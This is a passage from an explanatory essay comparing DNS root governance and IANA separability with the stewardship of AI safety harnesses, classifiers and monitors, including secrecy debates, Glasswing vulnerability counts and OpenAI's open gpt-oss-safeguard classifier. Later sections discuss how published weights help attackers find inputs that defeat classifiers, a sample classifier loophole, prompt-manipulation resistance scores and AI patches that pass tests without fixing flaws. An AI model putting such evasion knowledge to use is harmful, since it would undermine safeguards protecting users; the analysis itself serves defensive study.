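None of the rivals replaced ICANN's root or gained lasting recognition from it. The main ones would have preferred to join it. Image Online Design, Name.Space and the founders of New.net had all applied to ICANN and failed. Name.Space sued ICANN in 2012 and lost. Image Online Design never got .web into the official root. In 2016, a bidder with money from Verisign, which runs .com, offered $135 million for .web at auction.

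ICANN opened applications widely in 2012 and has since added more than 1,200 top-level domains. The dispute about rival roots faded as it did so, according to the Internet Governance Project, which Mueller helped to found. This fits his view that scarcity caused the dispute, but it doesn't show that the rivals forced ICANN to change. In Mueller's own history, the rivals responded to ICANN, growing when it was slow to add names and shrinking when it seemed about to add some. The best evidence that they influenced ICANN is the .web decision, but even there Cerf may simply have thought it unfair to take the name. ICANN then waited more than a decade to open applications widely, so the pressure on it can't have been very strong.

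Mueller thought a large enough company could have succeeded where New.net failed. If Microsoft or a big internet provider had switched its customers to a new root that still included all of ICANN's names, millions of people would have moved without doing anything. LibreOffice gained many users this way when Ubuntu adopted it. A national government could also order its internet providers to switch. Rival roots might therefore restrain ICANN a little even now, but the threat comes from a few very powerful organisations with their own interests.

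### Moving the work instead of copying the list

Separability is a right, fixed in advance, to move a function from one operator to another. With it, a shared list can get a new maintainer without anyone creating a second list. A fork of the root needs every resolver to change its settings, but resolvers can keep their settings if only the list's operator changes.

ICANN's users gained such rights, or confirmed the ones they had, when the US government gave up its oversight of the internet's central lists in 2016. Three groups depend on these lists and on a service called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which used to be a department of ICANN. The names community uses the root zone file. The numbers community consists of the five regional registries that hand out numerical addresses. The protocol community, mainly the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), writes technical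 standards and needs a public record of the codes those standards use.

In August 2016 ICANN created a separate nonprofit company, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), to take over this work. PTI has its own accounts, a written contract and a defined list of duties. Anyone who wanted to move an internal department would first have to work out which of the organisation's shared staff, accounts and contracts belonged to it. PTI is also small, with a budget of about $11.5 million for the 2027 financial year and 19 full-time positions devoted entirely to its work, according to BTW Media, an outlet that covers internet infrastructure.

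PTI depends on ICANN, though. ICANN is its only member, elects all five directors, chooses its president and provides all its funding. ICANN also supplies legal, financial and security services, which a new operator would have to replace. BTW Media concludes that PTI's creators wanted to make the work easier to move and never meant PTI to resist ICANN.

#### How the names community could leave

Taking the naming work away from PTI requires a long series of approvals. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) lay down these steps:

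1. A review team examines PTI's performance and recommends starting a separation process. ICANN must start a review at least every five years, and there can be a special review if PTI fails to fix a serious problem.
2. Two councils, one for country domains such as .de and one for generic domains such as .org, each approve the recommendation by a supermajority.
3. After public comment, ICANN's board approves it. The board can refuse only by a two-thirds vote.
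4. The Empowered Community, a body through which ICANN's main constituent groups can overrule certain board decisions, has a chance to reject the board's approval.
5. A working group then decides what to do. It might invite bids from new operators, and PTI could bid too.
6. Before ICANN carries out any of the working group's recommendations, the councils, the board and the Empowered Community go through the same approvals again.

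The process protects a vital service from a hasty change, but it also gives ICANN's board a say in whether its own subsidiary loses the work. If two-thirds of the board vote to reject the change, ICANN must hold a public forum and the board must vote again, but the board can still reject it.

Even a successful separation would leave ICANN with its most valuable power, deciding which top-level domains should exist and who should run them. PTI processes changes to the root zone file, so replacing it with a new operator would not bring Image Online Design any closer to getting .web. The bylaws also forbid the review team to make recommendations about ICANN's policies on top-level domains.

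#### How the other two communities could leave

The numbers community has a simpler way to leave. It signed a contract with ICANN in June 2016 and pays for the service, initially $650,000 a year. According to BTW Media's *The IANA numbering services SLA and its enforcement gap*, the contract renews automatically every five years, but the regional registries can decline to renew it, and it provides for a successor.

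The protocol community had the right to leave long before 2016. Under the agreement in Carpenter's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning the Technical Work* (2000), either the IETF or ICANN can cancel with six months' notice. *Response to the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group (ICG) Request for Proposals* (Lear and Housley, 2016) explains that the IETF would then choose another operator. The choice belongs to the Internet Architecture Board, which also argued for a single root. This role is consistent with that argument because a list can remain unique when its operator changes.

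#### Whether anyone has left

None of the three communities appears to have used its exit.

| What the list contains | Who can move the work | How | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | The two councils and ICANN's board, unless the Empowered Community objects | Two rounds of approvals | Two regular reviews, no separation |
| Numbers | The five regional registries | Decline to renew a five-year contract | The 2016 contract is still in force |
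| Protocol codes | The IETF, through the Internet Architecture Board | Six months' notice | PTI still does the work |

For names, ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025) found that the Empowered Community had never acted under the separation rules. The review team found no weakness in PTI's performance, and none of the four recommendations in ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Final Report* (2025) concerned separation. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* records that the board approved all four that September. The board also approved bylaw changes on monitoring and reviews in May 2026, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026), but these did not change the article on separation.

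The NRO, the regional registries' joint body, still lists the 2016 contract as current, with an amendment from November 2024, in its *IANA Numbering Service Level Agreement*. The operator's users have had little reason to leave. A review committee found that the numbering service performed as expected throughout 2025, according to CADE's *Review finds IANA numbering services met performance targets in 2025* (2026). Lear and Housley wrote in 2016 that the IETF had never had a dispute with the operator that the two sides couldn't resolve.

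PTI may work well partly because its customers could replace it. But the work is mostly clerical, and it seems to have caused little trouble under the old system either. Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* notes that there is no record of the US government refusing to validate a root zone change that ICANN wanted. The exits have therefore never been seriously tested, and nobody knows how well a transfer would go. PTI's contract requires a transition plan, much like the "living will" that the POSI Adopters recommend for scholarly services. The second review team suggested making sure that the public could read the plan.

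### The attempted sale of .org

The operators of individual top-level domains can also abuse their position. The nonprofit Public Interest Registry has run .org, which many charities use, since 2003. The registry belongs to the Internet Society and passes much of its income to the society. On 13 November 2019 the two organisations announced that Ethos Capital, a newly formed private equity firm, would buy the registry for about $1.1 billion and turn it into a for-profit company.

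More than 10.5 million names ended in .org. Their holders could switch retailers, but every retailer depended on the same registry. A charity that moved to .net would have to change its email addresses and printed material, and keep paying for the old name so that strangers couldn't take it over. Most charities would presumably rather pay an extra $20 a year. If every holder did so, the registry's owner would collect another $210 million a year, more than twice the registry's total revenue in 2018. This worry was more pressing because ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices only a few months before the sale.

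Forking the registry would not have helped the charities, because even if they had obtained its whole database and run it on their own servers, the root zone file would still have directed everyone to Public Interest Registry.

The buyer tried to reassure them. The registry offered to limit price rises until June 2027 and to set up a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to its policies on censorship and personal data. But the registry's own board would have had to approve the council's members. In ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), the directors objected that the council "could become captured by or beholden to" the owners' financial interests. They also objected that the registry would have to repay a $360 million loan that would benefit the seller and the investors. And they doubted that ICANN should have to enforce promises to charities when the existing nonprofit already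 kept those promises through its own structure.

On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, told ICANN that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" of the sale and that he would take whatever action was necessary to protect nonprofits. ICANN refused its consent on 30 April, and the Internet Society kept the registry.

ICANN could refuse the sale because its contract with Public Interest Registry required the registry to get ICANN's written approval for a change of control. ICANN could not withhold that approval unreasonably. Public pressure also contributed. ICANN received more than 30 letters about the sale, and protesters delivered a petition to its Los Angeles offices.

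It is harder to judge how much the attorney general's letter mattered. ICANN is a California nonprofit, so he had legal powers over it, and it refused only 15 days after he wrote. The board said that his letter supported its decision but did not determine it. By then ICANN had spent five months asking questions and agreeing to extensions, which suggests that it had not made up its mind. Whatever the letter's influence, ICANN clearly needed the clause to refuse. Authorities in Pennsylvania, where the registry is incorporated, had not yet approved its conversion to a for-profit company and might have stopped the sale even if ICANN had not.

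The case also complicates Mueller's argument, because the monopoly that let ICANN keep New.net out also let it protect the charities. Public Interest Registry needed ICANN's consent because .org is worth very little outside ICANN's root. If a rival root had been equally popular, the registry's new owners could have threatened to move there.

### When a safety tool is like the root

The holders of .org names could not leave because each name has to lead everyone to the same organisation. The equivalent question for a safety tool is whether different parties have to use the same one, and what goes wrong if they don't.

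For many uses, the pharmacy company can switch tools without waiting for others if Larch changes one to its own advantage. The company can test its chatbot with Larch's harness, a fork of it, or a program its engineers wrote, and the results are useful whether or not anyone else uses the same program. The same is true of the classifier that checks customers' messages and the monitor that looks for suspicious patterns.

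When people use a tool to compare things, a fork needs to match the original. If one supplier publishes a score from Larch's harness and another publishes a score from a fork, a buyer can't tell which model is better unless the two programs give the same results. This need can apply to one use of a tool and not to another. A newspaper that used Perspective to filter its comments could replace it with any decent classifier, but a researcher who wanted to compare a new model with published toxicity scores needed Perspective itself.

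Mueller's three types carry over fairly well. A fork that keeps all of Larch's tests unchanged and adds some of its own resembles Type 2, since old scores remain comparable and only the new tests lack an audience. A fork that changes an existing test resembles Type 3, because one test name now refers to two different measurements. People who fork a biased harness usually want to change an existing test, so to correct the bias they have to give up comparability with the biased scores. When Larch shortened the limit on replies, its competitor's score fell from 94% to 86%. A fork that restored the old limit would report 94% again, and buyers would see two scores for one model on what looked like the same test.

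Recognition by a regulator or a large buyer can give Larch even more control. Suppose a hospital group buys only chatbots that score at least 90% on Larch's harness. The competitor's model scores 86% there and 94% on the fork, so it loses the contract even if every engineer involved agrees that the fork is fairer. Copying the harness doesn't make the hospital group accept the copy's scores.

Recognition is easier to move than a network effect, however. Millions of separate choices keep ICANN's root in place, but the hospital group could accept the fork's scores by changing one line in its purchasing rules. It could also avoid the problem from the start by describing the test it wants and accepting any harness that reproduces a set of published results. It would need a standard for which forks to accept. Mueller saw the same difficulty with rival roots, because if ICANN had recognised every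 new one, anybody could have claimed a popular name by setting up a server.

#### Where the comparison fails

Conflicting safety scores are much less harmful than conflicting DNS answers because each score can be labeled with the name and version of the harness that produced it. A DNS resolver accepts one answer and cannot detect that another exists, whereas a buyer can compare two labeled scores. A developer can also run both versions of the harness and publish both results, though this requires a second set of tests.

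Users of a fork can often rebuild the history of results they leave behind, too. Pozzobon's team rescored the output of all 37 models in HELM to produce a new ranking. The maintainers of a forked harness could do the same for models they could still run or whose replies somebody had saved. They would have more trouble with closed models that the developers had withdrawn. The operators of a rival root have no comparable shortcut, because they have to persuade resolver operators all over the world to use it.

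Replacing a safety tool also requires agreement from far fewer people than replacing the root does. If a few large buyers and the operators of the best-known public rankings switched to a fork of Larch's harness, most developers would probably follow. This makes a safety tool easier to replace, even where comparability matters a lot.

In other respects, users of a lab's safety tool have less protection than users of the DNS. ICANN's bylaws forbid it to compete, as a registry or a retailer of names, with the organisations its policies affect, whereas a lab that owns a harness may be selling one of the models under test. Before anyone tried to sell .org, contracts already gave an outside body the right to refuse the sale. AI tools could have similar contracts, but an open licence doesn't provide that protection. Promptfoo's licence allowed users to copy the code but gave them no say in whether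 OpenAI could buy the company.

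## Whether secrecy protects a defence

Releasing a safety tool under an open licence also gives it to the people it is meant to stop. How much this weakens the tool depends on how much protection it got from secrecy. Military cryptographers were debating the value of secrecy in the nineteenth century, and software companies took up the question again in 2026, once AI models had become good at finding flaws in published code.

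### What Kerckhoffs claimed

A cipher has a method, which is the procedure for scrambling a message, and a key, which is a short secret that the two sides share and can change whenever they like. Everyone who sends or reads messages has to know the method. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army's security should not depend on hiding the method, and that the method should be one that "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", as *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) translates it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

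Engineers now use "security by obscurity" as an insult, but people who object to it may be making any of three claims.

The boldest claim is that secrecy adds nothing to a defence. Hall and colleagues disagree, although they favour openness. If engineers build the best protections they can and also keep the design secret, attackers have to work out the design before they can look for a way in.

Kerckhoffs meant that nobody should rely on secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has found it, so a company that counts on nobody finding it may feel safer than it is.

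Some people also claim that secrecy does harm by keeping out reviewers who would have found and reported flaws. Hall and colleagues think decades of experience support this claim. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix the flaws promptly.

Kerckhoffs's principle therefore doesn't settle whether the pharmacy company should make its classifier public. The company could avoid relying on secrecy by adding a monitor and human reviewers, and still keep the classifier's weights private because that slows attackers down. Anyone who wants the weights published has to show that outside reviewers would help the defence more than the weights would help attackers.

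### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, thought that in ideal conditions the two would cancel out. He first made the argument in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, and *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* sets out the steps:

1. Testers find the most obvious bugs first. A bug that causes a failure every ten minutes turns up almost at once, while a rare one may survive for years.
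2. In a large program with many bugs, the failure rate after *t* hours of testing is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate.
3. Suppose that hiding the source code makes each bug λ times harder to find. If the testers had the code and the attackers don't, the attackers find flaws at the lower rate of *K*/(λ*t*).
4. If the testers didn't have the code either, their *t* hours were worth only *t*/λ. The attackers' rate is then *K*/(λ × *t*/λ), and the two λs cancel to leave *K*/*t*, the same as for an open program.

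Anderson cites an estimate that λ, the factor by which secrecy slows the search for bugs, is between 3 and 5 for mature software. At 5, a bug that would otherwise take ten minutes to find takes 50. This slows attackers, but it also slows testers, who therefore leave five times as much for attackers to find.

Although a company's own engineers can always see the code, Anderson argues that a large commercial product also has tens of thousands of outside testers, whose work soon far outweighs the engineers', even if λ is as high as 100.

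Safety tools seldom have that many testers. Suppose Larch also makes a monitor, its engineers spend 1,000 hours looking for ways past it, outsiders spend 2,000 hours, and λ is 5. For simplicity, let *K* be 1. If Larch keeps the code secret, outsiders work five times more slowly, so their testing is equivalent to 400 hours with the code, and the total is 1,400. Attackers are slowed by the same factor and need about 7,000 hours to find a flaw. If Larch publishes the code, the testing totals 3,000 hours and attackers need about 3,000. Publication makes the monitor safer only if it attracts more than 4,000 extra hours of outside testing. A popular harness might attract that much, but a specialised monitor probably wouldn't.

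### When the balance tips

Anderson's theorem assumes that a program has enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, that the bugs are unrelated, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. He expected real systems to break these assumptions, and he wanted the theorem to draw attention to how they do.

Fixes are often late. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also put off installing fixes, because a fix can break something else. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks used flaws for which a fix already existed.

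Bugs can also be related. For about 20 years, hardly anyone outside the industry studied the special processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had protected the processors, but it had also let a family of weaknesses build up. Related bugs sometimes help defenders. Once most reported flaws in operating systems were of one type, the stack overflow, engineers built tools that blocked the entire type.

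A large number of rare bugs favours attackers. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's is about 0.1%.

The kind of tester matters as well as the number of hours. People who want to break a system tend to test it better than people whom the owner pays. When Sky encrypted the television channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who no longer had a legal way to watch it worked hard to break the encryption. When Anderson compared Windows and Linux, each had about fifty reported security flaws a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so by his formula it should have been that much more reliable. The similar number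 of flaws suggests that Linux had better code or better testers.

### Swire's model

Anderson considers an attacker who searches for bugs in a program, while Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, considers secrets of all kinds. Swire begins with two slogans that can't both be right everywhere: "there is no security through obscurity," from computer security experts, and "loose lips sink ships," from wartime posters.

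Swire tries to explain when each slogan holds by giving a high or low rating to each factor that makes secrecy useful. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) describes one of these factors, *L*, as how much an attacker learns from each attack. When *L* is low, a secret can last. A burglar who trips a hidden alarm may go to prison before using what they have learned. Someone who attacks a website can often try again a second later from another account, so secrets about websites tend not to last as long.

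The owner of a safety tool can influence *L*. Perspective returned a score, so anyone could see whether a small change of wording had brought a comment closer to the threshold. The pharmacy's chatbot only refuses or answers, which gives an attacker much less information per message, and the company can also limit the number of attempts and close suspicious accounts. Publishing the classifier's weights would remove these protections, because attackers could then test messages on their own computers.

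Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected to Swire's conclusion that computer security need not differ in logic from physical security. People notice when someone steals a chair, but they may not know that someone has hacked them. Anyone who relies on a secret may therefore go on relying on it long after an attacker has worked it out.

### Cal.com closes its code

Both models predate AI systems that can search a large program for flaws in hours. In April 2026 Cal.com, a company that makes scheduling software, decided that such systems had made open code riskier than closed code. It moved its main product from the Affero GPL to a proprietary licence, after about five years as an open-source company.

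In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Cal.com's chief executive, Pumfleet, wrote that breaking into an application used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI model systematically search public code for flaws. He compared open code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". He also complained that the new AI scanners each found different flaws, so Cal.com couldn't tell when its code was safe. He cited a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in a security-focused operating system as an example of the danger. It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* identifies the system as OpenBSD and adds that its developers have since fixed the flaw.

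Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* reports that Cal.com also quoted the head of Hex Security, who said that open-source applications were "5-10x easier to exploit" than closed ones. This is in effect an estimate of Anderson's λ. Even if it is right, it covers only the advantage to attackers, and open code is also easier for defenders to test.

Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, published the fullest reply. It argued that AI models can find flaws without the source code, by studying the finished program or experimenting with a running service, and that web applications already send much of their code to visitors' browsers. On this argument, closing the code shuts out more defenders than attackers. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* cites an AI model that found a bug in a 1986 Apple IIe program published only as machine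 code.

In Anderson's terms, AI may be pushing λ down towards 1, at which point secrecy gains nothing. The argument is strong for software that customers install, but weaker for Cal.com, which runs its product on its own servers, so attackers don't have the machine code to feed to a model. Discourse concedes that closing the code may hide some details of what the server does.

Discourse's experience is better evidence. It had recently fixed 50 security problems in one monthly release, after GPT-5.4 scans that lasted several days. Before a person looked at a suspected flaw, an AI agent had to write a test that demonstrated it in a working copy of Discourse. The company put the cost of a full scan at about $2,000 at list prices, or about $50 on a subscription. Cal.com could presumably have bought similar scans whether or not it published its code. Publishing the code also lets other people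 scan it, but this helps only if they do so.

Discourse also doubted Cal.com's motives. Open code lets competitors copy a product, and open-source communities argue with the owner's decisions, so a company may close its code for commercial reasons and cite security because it sounds more respectable. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a later paper by Swire, treats security and competition as separate motives, each with its own calculation. Some of the facts fit Discourse's suspicion. Cal.com's production code already had new systems for logging in and handling data that the public version lacked, so attackers were learning less from the public code than the vault comparison implies. Cal.com still offers an open version, Cal.diy, but it lacks the team and business features, and its documentation sends commercial users to the paid product. On the other hand, Pumfleet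 said the company would reopen the code if the threat receded.

Pumfleet made a better argument a month later. *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr, 2026) records his debate with the blog's author, the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale. Pumfleet pointed out that Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model for finding flaws, might break his code, but he couldn't use it to defend himself. The chief executive thought the restriction helped defenders because it gave them time to fix their software before attackers had anything as good. He added that most software has never had a security review, so there was plenty to fix.

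They disagreed about which side gets the best tools first. Anderson's two λs cancel only if both sides gain equally from seeing the code. A steward whose model is older than the attackers' would have good reason to delay publishing the code, while one with early access to the best model would have less reason to delay.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Discourse had staff who could fix 50 flaws in a month, but many open-source projects lack such staff. The best public figures on this come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. Selected organisations use Mythos on their own programs, while Anthropic scans open-source projects, reports flaws to their maintainers and keeps a public ledger.

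By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 5,276 flaws after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked fixed, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and it had not yet reported the remaining 193.

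Anthropic (2026) gives a higher count on its dashboard, where maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 include only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. The higher figure is probably the better measure of repair, but it is still only 12% of the reported flaws.

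The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched has grown since the spring. By 22 May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to totals quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). But the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled over the same period, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic later found duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

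Many of the reports may not deserve a fix. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% as real, but that figure includes flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to address. The rate was much lower for a later batch that Anthropic sent to the maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the project rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to judge nine. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is reassuring, although Aitel's point applies here too, since nobody can count attacks that victims haven't noticed. VulnCheck's figures are more useful than its headline, and Cornelißen notes that the company sells data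 on security flaws.

Checking possible vulnerabilities is a bottleneck, as is fixing them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The new service moves some of that work to maintainers, who can ask for scans and sort through the results themselves.

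AI could also write the patches, but it has been less reliable at this. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Some of their patches passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. Newer models may do better, and results from six difficult flaws are weak evidence of how well models patch easy ones.

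These figures undermine Anderson's assumption that somebody fixes each flaw immediately. They don't show that closed software is safer, because Glasswing's public figures leave out any flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. The number of people available to fix flaws may matter more than the licence. ROOST, already short of engineers, could struggle to handle a few hundred reports about Osprey, however good they were.

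A backlog makes temporary secrecy more valuable. Security researchers usually tell a developer about a flaw privately and publish it after a delay, so that users can install a fix first. Anthropic follows this practice in its ledger, which lists a digital fingerprint of each flaw but leaves out the details until a deadline passes. Projects with open code can keep this kind of secrecy, but it takes work. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many reports.

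### Keys, patches and retraining

Most of this experience carries over to a harness, which is ordinary code that programmers can patch, and to a monitor's code. A monitor's rules can also work a little like a key. If customers learn that thirty requests an hour set off an alert, the pharmacy company can lower the limit to twenty that afternoon. The new limit is much easier to guess than a real key, because only a few limits are practical, but guessing may set off the alert.

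A cipher can be used again after a leak because its key is separate from its method. A key of 128 binary digits has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, far too many to try, so an attacker who knows the method but not the key can't read the messages. If the key leaks, the two sides keep the method and choose a new key. The leaked key may still open old messages, but it won't open new ones.

A software bug is harder to deal with, but programmers can usually trace it to a specific part of the code. Once they had found the missing length check behind Heartbleed, they could add it, explain why that stopped the attack, and test the fix. Every server that installed the patch was safe from that attack, even though attackers could read the new code.

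A trained classifier has no key to replace and no single faulty line of code to correct. Suppose customers discover that the pharmacy's classifier allows requests for painkillers that are said to be for a sick dog. The mistake comes from a very large number of weights, which the classifier also uses to judge every other message. The company can collect and label a few thousand of these requests and train the classifier further on them. The new version will probably catch requests about dogs, and perhaps about cats, but it may still miss requests about horses or start blocking honest questions about veterinary medicine. The engineers can measure its errors on the examples they have, but they can't confirm by inspecting the weights that the weakness is gone.

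Two of Anderson's conditions seem especially doubtful here. People can phrase a request in so many ways that a classifier probably has a huge number of rare weaknesses, the situation that favours attackers most. The weaknesses are probably related, too. That could help defenders, if training against one trick also blocks similar ones, or attackers, if one successful trick leads them to many others, as happened with the cash-machine processors.

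Publishing the classifier makes retraining it even less useful. If the company releases the new weights, an attacker can repeat the automated search on them and keep whatever works. If the classifier is secret, retraining forces the attacker to start guessing again through the website, where the monitor may detect the attempts. Secrecy therefore probably protects a classifier more than it protects a harness, even if it only delays the attacker.

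Keeping a classifier's weights secret may not shut out all outside reviewers. Outside researchers found Perspective's bias against African-American English without seeing its weights, by testing it and looking at the scores. An owner could allow the same kind of testing, perhaps only by approved researchers, to keep the scores from attackers. This would help outsiders find the classifier's mistakes, but they couldn't keep it running if the owner shut it down.

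## Classifiers and monitors whose workings are public

A classifier probably gains more from secrecy than a harness does, but in October 2025 OpenAI let anyone download the weights of one, gpt-oss-safeguard. Researchers disagreed about whether this would help attackers or defenders more. Discord published the software for its monitor, Osprey, but not its full set of rules.

### How a policy-reading classifier works

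To build an ordinary classifier, engineers write a policy, label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under it, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The model never receives the policy and learns only a rough version of it from what the unsafe examples have in common, so the engineers have to retrain the model when the policy changes.

A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy along with the item to judge, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. The model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, and the developer decides what to do with the verdict.

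Suppose the pharmacy company's policy forbids the chatbot to arrange a prescription drug for anyone without a prescription, but allows it to renew one already on file. A customer writes that they have run out of blood pressure tablets, their doctor is away, and they would like "the usual ones". The classifier might reason that the customer wants a prescription drug, that "the usual ones" suggests an earlier prescription, and that the exception may therefore apply. If the company later stops renewing prescriptions through the chatbot, its staff can delete the exception, and the classifier will apply the new policy to the next message.

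OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company gave a model policies and items to label, and rewarded it for matching the judgments of human experts. The aim was to teach the model to apply policies in general, including ones it had never seen.

The written reasoning can show staff which part of a policy is unclear, but they can't fully rely on it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

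The model is also slow and expensive to run on every message. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI addresses this by using small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, instead skips the written reasoning. It takes in a policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for several categories at once. It is fast enough for live chat, according to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026). OpenAI concedes that an ordinary classifier may still be more accurate where a company has tens of thousands of well-labelled examples.

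### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI released two sizes of the model, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It published the weights but not the training data. ROOST, which helped test the model, wrote in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that the release "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This is true of the copies people already have, which protects them against capture, but attackers can keep their copies too.

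ROOST also described gpt-oss-safeguard as a model already in use in important products. OpenAI describes it more narrowly, as an open-weight implementation of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, and tested the two as separate models. Safety Reasoner, which remains private, checks images and videos while OpenAI's systems are generating them. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. An attacker who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard therefore gets a model similar to the one OpenAI uses to defend its own systems, but not the same model.

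OpenAI's main test gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model judged it correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. The general-purpose models from which OpenAI built the two classifiers scored about 32%, so the extra training helped a lot. On two public sets of moderation examples, the released models scored within about two points of Safety Reasoner.

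None of these tests measured how well the classifier works when someone tries to fool it. The technical report does test resistance to manipulation, but with the model acting as a chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against. One test checked whether a user's message could get the model to break an instruction from its operator. The smaller model resisted 51% of the time, down from 64% for the model it was built from, and the larger one resisted 73% of the time, down from 78%. OpenAI did not know why they had become worse. The results may not carry over to classification, but they are a little worrying because a policy-reading classifier has to process hostile text alongside its instructions.

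Outsiders have since tested how well the model follows policies. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first policy had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed similar rules in terms of newly invented concepts. A model had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

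| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

Exceptions are common in real policies, and the pharmacy company's has one. The larger classifier almost never got the full list right when given a whole policy with exceptions. It did much better when given one rule at a time, along with any other rules that affected that rule. The company could split its policy into separate checks, but it would have to pay for many more checks.

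The scoring is strict. A typical conversation broke five to seven rules, and a model that missed even one got no credit. The pharmacy company may only need to know whether a message breaks any rule, which is easier. AI models wrote the conversations and policies, though human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked.

### The dispute over the release

A week after the release, Nolan (2025) reported the views of four researchers in *OpenAI’s new safety tools*. One of them, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the Mila institute, said publishing the classifiers "can help attackers as well as defenders" and would make it easier to get past them and similar safeguards.

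Research generally finds that people who have a model's weights can more easily find inputs that defeat it, and that some of those inputs also defeat other models, including closed ones. Services that run gpt-oss-safeguard are the most exposed. OpenAI is less exposed, because a weakness in the public model may not carry over to Safety Reasoner.

A service can still keep its policy private. An attacker who has the weights but not the pharmacy company's policy can't test messages under the exact conditions the company uses. This gives the company some protection, though probably not much, since most pharmacies' policies on prescription drugs will be similar.

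Some developers accept Krueger's point and publish anyway. *RePolicy* (2026) presents an open safeguard for AI agents, released with its training examples to help other researchers. It acknowledges that the examples may reveal weaknesses attackers can use, and advises against relying on the safeguard alone where the stakes are high.

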